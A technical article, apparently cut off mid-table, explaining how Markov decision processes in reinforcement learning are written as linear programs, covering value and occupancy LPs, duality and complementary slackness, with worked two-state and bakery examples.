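# Linear programming in reinforcement learning: occupancy measures, dual variables and their uses since 2017

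## Markov decision processes and linear programming duality

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning concerned with choosing a sequence of actions, each of which earns a reward and changes the situation for the next choice. Linear programming, a branch of optimisation, finds the largest or smallest value of a linear function whose variables must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. The usual model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process, can be written exactly as a linear program, which has a dual, a second linear program that describes the same problem with different variables. Operations researchers worked this out around 1960. Reinforcement learning researchers mostly used a recursive equation due to Richard Bellman instead, and returned to linear programs in earnest only around 2016.

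### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), where s′ is the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The starting state is drawn from an initial distribution μ₀. An agent chooses actions according to a policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s.

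A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives a reward t steps ahead the weight γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps off counts for about 35% of an immediate one. The state value V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards under policy π. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the same sum when the agent first takes action a and only then follows π. Each gives the other:

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q^π(s,a)

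Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′)

*Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality* (Nachum and Dai, 2020) measures a policy by its normalised return, which is (1−γ) times the expected discounted sum of rewards from the initial distribution. The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1−γ), so the factor (1−γ) puts the return on a per-step scale. At γ = 0.9, a value of 18 is equivalent to a constant reward of 1.8 per step.

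According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), David Blackwell proved in 1965 that an ordinary discounted MDP with finitely many actions has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. A policy therefore gains nothing by also using the history of the process.

### A two-state example

All the following sections use one small MDP as an example. It is deterministic, with states 1 and 2 and actions "stay" and "move". The discount factor is 0.9 and the agent starts in state 1.

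| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Optimal action value Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | 1 | 1 | 17.2 |
| 1 | move | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | stay | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | move | 0 | 1 | 16.2 |

The agent can stay in state 1 forever, for a discounted return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Or it can give up the first reward, move to state 2 and collect 2 a step from then on, for a return of 0.9 × 20 = 18. The normalised returns are 1 and 1.8. Moving is better at any discount factor above 0.5.

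### The Bellman equation and fixed-point methods

The optimal value V*(s) is the largest value that any policy achieves from s. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

V*(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ]

In the example, this gives two equations, V*(1) = max{1 + 0.9V*(1), 0.9V*(2)} and V*(2) = max{2 + 0.9V*(2), 0.9V*(1)}. Their solution is V*(1) = 18 and V*(2) = 20. A policy that takes a maximising action in every state (a "greedy" policy) is optimal. The maximum makes the equations nonlinear, so ordinary linear algebra does not solve them.

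Value iteration solves these equations by putting a guess for V into the right-hand side, taking the result as the new guess, and repeating. Starting from zero, the values for the two states are (1, 2), then (1.9, 3.8), then (3.42, 5.42), and they keep rising. Blackwell showed that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to a single fixed point. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting bounds. In the example, the largest error after k sweeps exactly equals its bound, 20 × 0.9ᵏ. Getting within 0.1 of the true values takes 51 sweeps, and would take 757 if γ were 0.99.

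The policy usually stops changing before the values converge. In the example, the maximising action in state 1 is "stay" for two sweeps and "move" from the third onwards. The general guarantee is much weaker. If every value is within ε of the optimum, the greedy policy loses at most 2γε/(1−γ), or 18ε at γ = 0.9.

Ronald Howard introduced policy iteration, which computes the value of the current policy, switches to the greedy policy for those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. If the agent starts by staying in every state, the values are 10 and 20. Moving from state 1 is worth 18, more than the 10 from staying, so the policy switches there, and the next round changes nothing. With 50 states and 50 actions there are about 10⁸⁵ deterministic policies, and according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, policy iteration finds the best one in a handful of rounds.

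### Simulators, live interaction and logs

Value iteration and policy iteration both need the transition probabilities and rewards in full. A learner seldom has these and instead has one of three kinds of information.

A generative model is a simulator that returns a sampled next state and reward for any state-action pair the learner chooses. In the two-state example, the learner could query the action of staying in state 2 immediately. Online learning is harder because the agent has to move through the states itself, so it can learn the reward for staying in state 2 only by giving up a reward to go there. In the offline setting, the learner has a fixed log of transitions (s, a, r, s′), whose state-action pairs follow some data distribution d^D, and cannot collect more. If the agent that generated the log always stayed in state 1, the log contains no information about the better reward in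 state 2, and no algorithm can recover it.

Nachum and Dai distinguish offline learning from "off-policy" learning, which readers often treat as synonyms. An off-policy method can learn from actions that another policy chose and may still be able to collect new data, whereas an offline method cannot collect any.

Q-learning is the best-known way of carrying the Bellman equation over to samples. After each transition it nudges one entry of a table:

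Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here α is the step size. With α = 0.5 and a table of zeros, one step of staying in state 2 raises that entry to 1, and a later move from state 1 raises the entry for that move to 0.45. Updates carry the effect of the higher reward back to earlier states one transition at a time. With a full table, suitable step sizes and repeated visits to every state-action pair, Q-learning converges to Q*.

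When a problem is too large for a table, a formula with adjustable weights must approximate the values, and the estimates can diverge. Suppose a single weight w represents both states of the example, with V(1) = w and V(2) = 2w, and the log contains only moves from state 1 to state 2. Each update moves w towards the target 0 + 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. Because the target is always above w and rises with it, w keeps growing, by 8% per update at a step size of 0.1. Starting from 1, w reaches about 2,200 after a hundred updates, though no value in this MDP exceeds 20.

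In 1995, Leemon Baird published a six-state MDP in which the weights of Q-learning diverge to infinity. Such divergence requires a combination of bootstrapping (building estimates on other estimates), data from a policy other than the one under study, and function approximation. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto later named this combination the "deadly triad". TD-Gammon, the backgammon program of the 1990s, bootstrapped with a neural network and reached expert level, but it learned from games that its own current policy played. The triad can cause divergence but does not always do so, and many working systems contain all three.

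### Linear programs, prices and slack

Suppose a bakery has 10 kg of flour and 8 hours of oven time. It can make loaves, cakes and pies, including fractions of each.

| Product | Flour (kg) | Oven (hours) | Earns | Cost of inputs at the best prices | Best quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaf | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cake | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Pie | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

The baker's linear program is to choose non-negative quantities that earn as much as possible within the two limits. The best plan is six loaves and two cakes, which earns 26.

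Now suppose a neighbour wants to buy the whole stock of flour and oven time. The neighbour sets a price for each, high enough that the inputs of every product cost at least what the product earns, since otherwise the baker would rather bake. Subject to that, the neighbour wants the smallest total bill. This is the dual program. Its variables are prices, one for each limit in the baker's program, and its constraints correspond one to one to the products. The best prices are 1 per kilogram and 2 per hour, and the bill comes to 10 × 1 + 8 × 2 = 26. In general form the pair is:

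maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0

minimise b·y subject to Aᵀy ≥ c and y ≥ 0

Weak duality says that no permitted plan earns more than the resources cost at any permitted prices. The proof is one line: c·x ≤ (Aᵀy)·x = y·(Ax) ≤ y·b. This bounds the optimum before anyone has found it. For example, eight loaves earn 24, and permitted prices of 3 for flour and 0 for oven time give a bill of 30. The best plan therefore earns between 24 and 30, so the baker could earn at most 6 more, which is the duality gap. Strong duality is the theorem that if either program has an optimum, then both do, and their optimal values are equal, so the gap at the optimum is zero.

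Each price is a "shadow price", the gain from one more unit of the resource. With 11 kg of flour, the best plan becomes five loaves and three cakes, which earns 27, one more than before. An extra kilogram is worth 1 only between 8 and 16 kg. Beyond 16 kg, only the oven limits production, so more flour is worth nothing.

Complementary slackness links the two solutions. A resource with some left over has price zero, and a product whose inputs cost more than it earns has quantity zero. A pie would use inputs worth 6 to earn 5, so the bakery makes none. If the baker also had fifty tins and each item needed one, 42 would be left over, so the price of a tin would be zero.

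If a constraint is an equation rather than a limit, its dual variable can be positive or negative. For example, a requirement to use exactly 10 kg of flour can hurt as well as help. In an MDP, the constraints on how often a policy visits each state are equations, so their dual variables can have either sign.

The Lagrangian combines the objective and constraints into one function, L(x,y) = c·x + y·(b − Ax). The baker chooses x to raise L and the neighbour chooses y to lower it. The optimal pair is a saddle point, where neither can gain by changing only their own choice. In the bakery, L is flat around this point. At the best prices, L equals 26 minus the number of pies, so any mixture of loaves and cakes gives 26, even one that needs more flour than there is. The best prices alone therefore do not determine how much to bake. At the best plan, both resources run out exactly, so L is 26 at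 any prices. Because of this flatness, methods that search for the saddle point by taking small steps up in x and down in y can circle it without converging.

### What each approach offers

An MDP can be solved with a pair of dual linear programs. The variables in one are the shares of discounted time that a policy spends on each state-action pair (its occupancy measure), and the variables in the other are the state values. The linear programs give the same optimal policy as the Bellman equation, so the choice between the two methods depends on what else a user wants.

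Fixed-point methods are simple and need little computation per step. They find the best action in every state at once, regardless of where the process starts. For a known MDP of moderate size, the contraction property of the exact Bellman update is enough to guarantee convergence. As the example of the runaway weight showed, that guarantee can fail when the update is combined with an approximation.

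The optimisation view supplies an objective to improve and a gap that measures how far a solution is from optimal. It also makes constraints easy to add. If the agent in the two-state example may spend at most half its discounted time in state 2, the program gains one linear inequality. The Bellman equation has no obvious place for this limit, because the right action in one state now depends on how much of the limit the policy uses elsewhere. Belomestny and colleagues note that, for a known MDP with rational data, linear programming also gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the length of the problem's description.

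Nachum and Dai find duality attractive for reinforcement learning because it allows mature convex optimisation techniques to be used instead of bootstrapped methods, which are difficult to optimise. They warn, however, that the search can be unstable or slow because the Lagrangian is linear in each of its two sets of variables.

### From 1960 to the revival

*Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models* (Manne, 1959) used the joint probabilities x_ij that the process is in state i and the decision is j as the unknowns. The journal version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (Manne, 1960), applied the idea to an inventory problem. Manne thought the technique might be an efficient alternative to Bellman's functional equations, and found the link between two separate fields interesting either way.

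Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, credits Guy de Ghellinck and Manne with each treating the long-run average reward per step, without discounting, in 1960, and F. d'Epenoux with treating the discounted case the same year. D'Epenoux (1963), in *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem*, later set out the combination of dynamic and linear programming in English. Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre, in *The Linear Programming Approach*, write that the first papers only rephrased the optimality equations as linear programs and did not start from how often a policy visits each state. This does not fit Manne, whose unknowns were such frequencies.

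Researchers worked on the average-reward case for two decades, and the two-state example shows the difficulty. Its best long-run average is 2 a step, which the agent earns by spending practically all its time in state 2. A program whose unknowns are long-run shares of time then returns zero for both actions in state 1, so it doesn't determine what to do there. An arbitrary choice might be "stay", which earns 1 a step forever. De Ghellinck and Manne had assumed that every policy keeps visiting every state. Eric Denardo and Bennett Fox wrote down programs for the general case in 1968, but extracting an optimal policy from them took several further steps. Denardo's *On Linear Programming in a Markov Decision Problem* (1970) applied a simple linear program to the undiscounted problem, repeatedly if necessary. By Kallenberg's account, he and Arie Hordijk found a direct rule in 1979. Discounting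 avoids the difficulty when the initial distribution gives every state some weight.

Early work also studied Markov decision processes with constraints. Kallenberg regards a chapter in Cyrus Derman's 1970 book on Markovian decision processes as the starting point of the subject. Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* showed that under suitable conditions the linear programs for such problems have no duality gap. Routledge describes his later book as dealing with a single controller who has several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.

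The work above assumed a known model. In 2003, Daniela Pucci de Farias and Benjamin Van Roy made large programs smaller by restricting the values to combinations of a few features, and around 2010 several groups used primal-dual methods to evaluate a fixed policy. Methods for learning the best policy from samples came later. In *Stochastic Primal-Dual Methods and Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Wang (2016) treated the Lagrangian as a saddle-point problem that can be solved using one sampled transition at a time, and proved the first bound on how many samples such a method needs. They designed the method partly to save memory. Other methods with good sample bounds stored a confidence interval for every combination of state, action and next state, whereas theirs stored one number per state-action pair plus the state values.

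In *Deep Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning*, Cho and Wang (2017) wrote that it "has remained open" whether linear programming applies to reinforcement learning. They replaced the tables with neural networks and found that plain gradient steps on the Lagrangian were unstable, so they added a penalty that pushes the Bellman inequalities towards equality. With this penalty, their method balanced a pole on a simulated cart after roughly 200 to 400 episodes. Over 100 trials, it learned faster than a standard one-step actor-critic, which trains a policy and a value function side by side. Cho and Wang concede that the comparison was not completely fair, because both methods used the same learning rates although their gradients differ in size.

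## Writing the decision problem as a linear program and solving it exactly

The Bellman optimality equation is nonlinear only because it sets V(s) equal to a maximum over actions. A number that equals the largest of several others is also at least as large as each of them, and that weaker condition is linear. Writing one condition per action gives the Bellman inequalities:

V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every state s and action a

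Many functions satisfy them. In the two-state example, a value of 100 in both states does, although no policy earns more than 20. The value LP looks for the smallest such function:

minimise (1−γ) Σ_s μ₀(s) V(s) subject to the Bellman inequalities

The unknowns are the state values, which can have either sign. The factor (1−γ) puts the optimum on the scale of the normalised return without changing the solution.

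### Why the solution is V*

Let T stand for one sweep of value iteration, so that TV is the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation. A function V satisfies the Bellman inequalities exactly when V ≥ TV in every state. T also preserves order, because raising the values of next states can never lower the result. Applying T repeatedly to both sides therefore gives

V ≥ TV ≥ T²V ≥ …

This sequence is value iteration started from V, so it converges to V*. Every function that satisfies the inequalities is therefore at least V* in every state, and V* satisfies them too. If all the weights μ₀(s) are positive, any other function that satisfies them has a larger weighted sum, so V* is the only solution. Cevher (2025) gives this proof in the lecture slides *Linear Programming* and notes that any positive weights lead to the same V*.

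For the two-state example, the four inequalities simplify to V(1) ≥ 10, V(1) ≥ 0.9V(2), V(2) ≥ 20 and V(2) ≥ 0.9V(1). The smallest values that satisfy them are V(2) = 20 and V(1) = 0.9 × 20 = 18. Texts that use costs instead of rewards reverse the inequalities. In the lecture notes *Linear programming formulation*, for example, V* is the largest function below its own Bellman update, and the value LP is a maximisation.

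### States with zero weight

The agent in the example always starts in state 1, so state 2 has weight zero and the proof of uniqueness does not apply. The solution is still unique, because minimizing the objective, 0.1V(1), requires V(1) = 18, and the inequality V(1) ≥ 0.9V(2) then prevents V(2) from exceeding 20. In general, the value LP determines V* at every state that has positive weight and at every state that an optimal policy reaches from there. If V exceeded V* at a reachable state, the constraints would force it above V* at the state before, and so on back to a starting state.

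The values can be wrong in states the agent never enters. If the agent starts in state 2 instead, the objective becomes 0.1V(2), and V(2) = 20 is optimal with any V(1) between 18 and 22.2. A solver might return V(1) = 22. The greedy policy would then stay in state 1, because staying appears to be worth 1 + 0.9 × 22 = 20.8 and moving is worth 18. This does no harm as long as the agent never enters state 1, but an agent later started there would earn 10 instead of 18.

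The remedy is to give every state a positive weight, which leaves V* unchanged but changes the objective. With weights of one half each, the optimum of the example is 1.9, the normalised return from a random start rather than from state 1. Very small weights bring back part of the problem. With weight 0.0001 on state 1, the values (19, 20) satisfy every inequality and exceed the optimum by only 0.00001, but their greedy policy stays in state 1 and loses 8 there. *Randomized Linear Programming Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem* (2017) warns that, in general, a small error in the linear program can mean an arbitrarily large error in the policy.

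### From the Lagrangian to the occupancy LP

To find the dual, attach a price μ(s,a) ≥ 0 to each Bellman inequality and add the priced violations to the objective:

L(V,μ) = (1−γ) Σ_s μ₀(s) V(s) + Σ_s,a μ(s,a) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s) ]

The aim is to minimise L over V and maximise it over μ. Collecting everything that multiplies a given V(s) leaves

L(V,μ) = Σ_s,a μ(s,a) r(s,a) + Σ_s V(s) [ (1−γ)μ₀(s) + γ Σ_s̃,ã P(s|s̃,ã) μ(s̃,ã) − Σ_a μ(s,a) ]

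V(s) can be any number, positive or negative. If the bracket for some state is not zero, the minimisation over V can push L down without limit. The maximisation over μ therefore has to make every bracket zero, and only the reward term remains. The result is the occupancy LP:

maximise Σ_s,a μ(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to Σ_a μ(s,a) = (1−γ)μ₀(s) + γ Σ_s̃,ã P(s|s̃,ã) μ(s̃,ã) for every state s, and μ ≥ 0

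The equations, called flow constraints, set the total weight on each state equal to 1−γ times the state's share of the starting distribution plus the discounted flow into it from all state-action pairs. Wang, Lizotte and colleagues (2008), in *Dual Representations for Dynamic Programming*, point out that any permitted μ is automatically a probability distribution. Adding the flow constraints over all states gives total = (1−γ) + γ × total, so the total is 1.

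Some papers leave out the factor (1−γ). *A note on optimization formulations of Markov decision processes* (Ying and Zhu, 2020) allows any positive weights, and its occupancies do not sum to 1. With weight 1 on state 1, the optimal occupancies in the example become 1 and 9 instead of 0.1 and 0.9, and the optimum is 18. The policy is the same under either convention, but code that mixes the two is wrong by a factor of 1/(1−γ).

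### Occupancies and policies

The occupancy measure of a policy π is

μ^π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γᵗ Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) explains the occupancy measure through a random stopping time. The process stops at step t with probability (1−γ)γᵗ, and the occupancy of a state-action pair is the probability that the agent is in that state and takes that action when the process stops. Under the best policy of the example, the agent is in state 1 only at step 0, where the process stops with probability 1−γ = 0.1, so μ(1,move) = 0.1 and μ(2,stay) = 0.9. In the long run the agent spends all its time in state 2, so these values are not long-run shares of time.

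The normalised return of a policy equals Σ μ^π(s,a) r(s,a), so the occupancy LP maximises the return if its feasible points are exactly the occupancy measures of policies. Proving this condition requires showing that every policy's occupancy measure is feasible and that every feasible point is the occupancy measure of some policy.

Every policy's occupancy satisfies the flow constraints. Summing the definition over actions gives a term for step 0 and a term for all later steps. The step 0 term is (1−γ)μ₀(s). At any later step, the agent is in s because it took some action ã in some state s̃ one step earlier and moved to s, so the later steps contribute γ Σ P(s|s̃,ã) μ^π(s̃,ã), which is the flow term.

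For the other direction, take any μ that satisfies the constraints, let ν(s) = Σ_a μ(s,a), and define the policy

π(a|s) = μ(s,a) / ν(s)

with arbitrary actions where ν(s) = 0. Substituting μ(s,a) = ν(s)π(a|s) turns the flow constraints into linear equations in ν alone. The state occupancy of π satisfies the same equations. If there were two solutions, their difference x would satisfy x = γP_πᵀx, where P_π holds the state-to-state transition probabilities under π. Multiplying by P_πᵀ cannot increase the sum of the absolute values of x, and multiplying by γ shrinks it, so x must be zero. Hence ν is the state occupancy of π, and μ is its occupancy measure.

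The first direction did not require the policy to be stationary. A policy that uses the whole history also has an occupancy measure, and the formula for π(a|s) gives a stationary policy with the same occupancies and therefore the same return for every reward function. This result is stronger than saying that some stationary policy is optimal.

Averaging two policies' occupancies generally gives a different policy from averaging their action probabilities. The policy that stays in state 1 has a return of 1, and the best policy has a return of 1.8. The average of their occupancies is μ(1,stay) = 0.5, μ(1,move) = 0.05 and μ(2,stay) = 0.45, with a return of 1.4. The policy extracted from it moves with probability 0.05/0.55, or one in eleven. Averaging the action probabilities in state 1 instead gives a policy that moves with probability one half and earns 1.73. The return is linear in the occupancies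 but not in the action probabilities. Ying and Zhu show that policy gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities, maximise the same objective as the occupancy LP after this nonlinear change of variables.

### Vertices and deterministic policies

The permitted occupancies form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. In the example there are four occupancies and two flow constraints, so the polytope is flat and two-dimensional. It is a triangle with these corners:

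| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | μ(1,stay) | μ(1,move) | μ(2,stay) | μ(2,move) | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | either | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| move | stay | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| move | move | 0 | 0.526 | 0 | 0.474 | 0 |

In general, every corner is the occupancy of a deterministic policy, and vice versa. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024), which studies how to steer another agent by placing rewards, includes a short proof. Suppose the occupancy of a deterministic policy were an average of two other permitted points. The occupancy is zero for every action the policy avoids, and occupancies cannot be negative, so both of the other points must be zero there too. They then lead to the same policy in every visited state, so all three points coincide and the occupancy must be a corner. Conversely, for any corner, some reward function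 makes that corner the only optimum. Every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so the corner must be the occupancy of one.

The same result follows from counting when all weights μ₀(s) are positive. With n states there are n flow constraints, so a vertex of the program has at most n positive entries. Each state has at least one positive entry, because its occupancy is at least (1−γ)μ₀(s). Each state therefore has exactly one action with positive occupancy.

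When some weights are zero, several policies can share a vertex. The example has four deterministic policies but only three vertices, because an agent that stays in state 1 never uses its action in state 2. The vertex shared by the two policies that stay in state 1 has one positive entry instead of the usual two, which is called degeneracy. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) analyses degeneracy for finite horizons, where one vertex can have several algebraic descriptions and several equivalent policies.

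A simplex solver moves from vertex to vertex and returns a deterministic policy. An interior-point solver moves through the polytope's interior and can return a mixture when several policies are optimal. For example, at γ = 0.5, staying in state 1 and moving to state 2 both have a normalised return of 1. Averaging their occupancies gives a policy that moves with probability one third, which is also optimal. A randomised policy for an ordinary MDP therefore indicates that policies tied or that the solver stopped before reaching an optimum.

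### Solving the two-state example by hand

With the agent starting in state 1, the flow constraints of the example are

μ(1,stay) + μ(1,move) = 0.1 + 0.9 [ μ(1,stay) + μ(2,move) ]

μ(2,stay) + μ(2,move) = 0.9 [ μ(1,move) + μ(2,stay) ]

Solving them for μ(1,move) and μ(2,stay) gives

μ(1,move) = 0.1 − 0.1μ(1,stay) + 0.9μ(2,move)

μ(2,stay) = 0.9 − 0.9μ(1,stay) − 1.9μ(2,move)

The objective, μ(1,stay) + 2μ(2,stay), becomes

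1.8 − 0.8μ(1,stay) − 3.8μ(2,move)

Raising either of the remaining occupancies lowers the return, so both are zero at the optimum. This leaves μ(1,move) = 0.1, μ(2,stay) = 0.9 and a return of 1.8. The value LP has the same optimum, 0.1 × 18 = 1.8.

The coefficients 0.8 and 3.8 are the slacks of the Bellman inequalities at V* = (18, 20), the amounts by which the left side exceeds the right:

| Pair | Occupancy | Slack |
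|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 0 | 18 − (1 + 16.2) = 0.8 |
| 1, move | 0.1 | 18 − (0 + 18) = 0 |
| 2, stay | 0.9 | 20 − (2 + 18) = 0 |
| 2, move | 0 | 20 − (0 + 16.2) = 3.8 |

In every row, the occupancy or the slack is zero, as complementary slackness requires. The flow constraints also hold. State 1 has an occupancy of 0.1, all of it from the start, and state 2 has 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.9.

The pattern holds for any V and any μ that satisfies the flow constraints:

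Σ μ(s,a) r(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ μ₀(s) V(s) − Σ μ(s,a) × slack(s,a)

The duality gap is therefore the average slack under the occupancy measure. Ying and Zhu use complementary slackness to show that a solution of the value LP satisfies the Bellman equation. With positive weights, every state has some action with positive occupancy. That action has zero slack, so V(s) equals the maximum on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation.

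The state values are also the shadow prices of the flow constraints. Moving the agent's start from state 1 to state 2 shifts 0.1 of starting flow from a state with value 18 to one with value 20, so the return rises by 0.1 × (20 − 18) = 0.2, to 2.

As in the bakery, the best prices alone do not determine the plan. At V*, the Lagrangian equals 1.8 − 0.8μ(1,stay) − 3.8μ(2,move) for every non-negative μ. Maximizing it sets μ(1,stay) and μ(2,move) to zero but leaves the other occupancies undetermined, so they must be found from the flow constraints.

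### Finite horizons and average rewards

If the process ends after a fixed number of steps, each step t needs its own occupancies, μ_t(s,a) = Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a). The occupancy LP becomes

maximise Σ_t Σ_s,a μ_t(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to Σ_a μ_0(s,a) = μ₀(s), Σ_a μ_t+1(s,a) = Σ_s̃,ã P(s|s̃,ã) μ_t(s̃,ã), and μ ≥ 0

Here μ₀(s) is still the initial distribution. The occupancies at each step sum to 1, and the extracted policy, π_t(a|s) = μ_t(s,a)/Σ_a′ μ_t(s,a′), can depend on the step, as the optimal policy must in the example. In state 1 with one step left, the agent should stay and collect 1. With two steps left, staying twice and moving once both earn 2. With three steps left, moving earns 4 and staying earns 3. Indexing by time makes the program larger, with 12 unknowns for three steps compared with four in the discounted program.

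*Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) shows that, in this setting, occupancies that satisfy the constraints and fall short of the optimum by ε give a policy that also falls short by ε, and the reverse holds too. This is also true in the discounted case, because the extracted policy has exactly the occupancies used to compute the program's objective. A greedy policy extracted from approximate values has no such guarantee, as we saw with the values (19, 20).

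For the long-run average reward, γ equals 1 and the starting term vanishes. Setting every occupancy to zero would then satisfy the flow constraints, so Nachum and Dai add the requirement that the occupancies sum to 1:

maximise Σ_s,a μ(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to Σ_a μ(s,a) = Σ_s̃,ã P(s|s̃,ã) μ(s̃,ã), Σ_s,a μ(s,a) = 1, and μ ≥ 0

The dual minimises ρ, the average reward, subject to ρ + h(s) ≥ r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) h(s′). The difference in h between two states measures how much better it is to start in one than in the other.

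Without the starting term, the link between occupancies and policies needs an extra assumption. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that each point that satisfies the constraints corresponds to a policy, and each vertex to a deterministic one, under the unichain assumption, which requires that under any given policy the process eventually settles into the same single group of states from every start. The two-state example violates this assumption. The occupancies μ(1,stay) = μ(2,stay) = 0.5 satisfy every constraint and give an objective value of 1.5, but the extracted policy stays in both states, so an agent that starts in state 1 earns 1 per step instead of 1.5.

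### Evaluating a fixed policy

A similar pair of programs computes the return of a given policy π. Nachum and Dai write it with action values as the unknowns:

minimise (1−γ) Σ_s,a μ₀(s) π(a|s) Q(s,a)

subject to Q(s,a) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′,a′ P(s′|s,a) π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′) for every s and a

The maximum over actions has gone, since π fixes how the agent continues. The dual has one flow constraint per state-action pair:

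maximise Σ_s,a μ(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to μ(s,a) = π(a|s) [ (1−γ)μ₀(s) + γ Σ_s̃,ã P(s|s̃,ã) μ(s̃,ã) ] and μ ≥ 0

There are now as many equations as unknowns, and their only solution is μ^π, whatever the objective. Nachum and Dai use this to replace the reward with another function of μ, such as a penalty that is easier to optimise. In the occupancy LP for finding the best policy, changing the objective generally changes the optimal policy.

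The minimising program gives the right return, but its Q is guaranteed to equal Q^π only at pairs that π reaches. Consider the best policy of the example, which moves in state 1 and stays in state 2. The program determines Q(1,move) = 18 and Q(2,stay) = 20. It requires only that Q(1,stay) be at least 17.2, because that pair does not appear in the objective or in any other inequality. A value of 100 is therefore also optimal, but using it to improve the policy would switch the action in state 1 to staying and cut the return from 1.8 to 1. Positive weights on all state-action pairs prevent this. Some methods for neural networks instead use a joint program over Q and V.

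### Size and running time

With n states and m actions, the value LP has n unknowns and nm inequalities. The occupancy LP has nm unknowns, n flow equations and nm sign constraints. For 50 states and 50 actions, the occupancy LP has 2,500 unknowns and 50 flow equations, but its polytope can have a vertex for nearly every one of the 10⁸⁵ deterministic policies. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) constructs finite-horizon problems in which k yes-or-no choices lead to 2ᵏ different expected totals. A solver never lists the vertices, so their number alone does not make the LP hard to solve.

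*Linear programming formulation* recommends the occupancy LP because it is generally the more efficient of the two to solve. Simplex solvers work with a matrix whose size depends on the number of constraints, so the occupancy LP's 50 equations are easier to handle than the other program's 2,500 inequalities. Most solvers return the dual variables along with the solution, so solving either program gives both V and μ.

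The simplex method is closely related to policy iteration. *Variance Reduced Value Iteration and Faster Algorithms for Solving Markov Decision Processes* (2017) describes it as "simple policy iteration", which changes the action in one state at a time, whereas Howard's version can change the actions in all states at once. If we start again from the policy that stays in every state, the slack for moving in state 1 is 10 − 18 = −8. The simplex method brings that state-action pair into the solution and reaches the optimum in one step.

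This connection weakens an old objection. In 1995, Littman, Dean and Kaelbling argued in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that linear programming did not seem to exploit the structure of MDPs, and that specialised algorithms held more promise. In 2011, Yinyu Ye proved that for a fixed discount factor, both the simplex method and policy iteration finish within a number of steps proportional to n²m/(1−γ) × log(n/(1−γ)). Such bounds are a poor guide to actual running times. For 50 states, 50 actions and γ = 0.9, this expression is about 8 million, but policy iteration takes only a handful of rounds in practice.

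Running-time bounds show how the methods scale with the discount factor. For a problem with n states and m actions, *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process* (2018) gives a running time of roughly n²m/(1−γ) for value iteration and n²·⁵m for the best linear programming method, ignoring logarithmic factors. By these bounds, linear programming is faster once 1/(1−γ) exceeds √n, which for 10,000 states means γ above 0.99. The true threshold is probably higher for many problems, because most transition tables are largely zeros, which value iteration can skip.

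In November 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to what *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts) describes as the two big open problems in optimisation. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a computer has checked the proofs. One result is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Applied to the value LP, it gives an exact method whose operation count, unlike Ye's bound, does not grow as γ approaches 1.

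The other result, discussed in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026), disproves the conjecture that a path of polynomial length along the edges connects any two vertices of a polytope. Since the simplex method follows edges, no rule for choosing its steps can make it fast from every starting vertex of every linear program. In an occupancy polytope, however, a path of at most n edges connects any two vertices, because changing a deterministic policy in one state moves along one edge or leaves the vertex unchanged.

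A linear programming solver is the better choice when the model is known, the number of states is moderate and the discount factor is close to 1. It is also better when the user needs shadow prices, a proof of near-optimality or extra constraints on costs. Value iteration suits large problems with sparse transitions and moderate discounting, since each iteration needs only one pass through the model. Policy iteration is a good default for a few thousand states without extra constraints, since solving n linear equations per round takes little compute at that size.

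### Checking a solution

A solver can stop early, and it is easy to make mistakes when building the constraints. Four checks catch most of these problems. The last column of the table shows them applied to a faulty pair for the two-state example, V = (19, 20) with μ(1,move) = 0.05 and μ(2,stay) = 0.95.

| Check | How to compute it | Correct result | Faulty pair |
|---|---|---|---|
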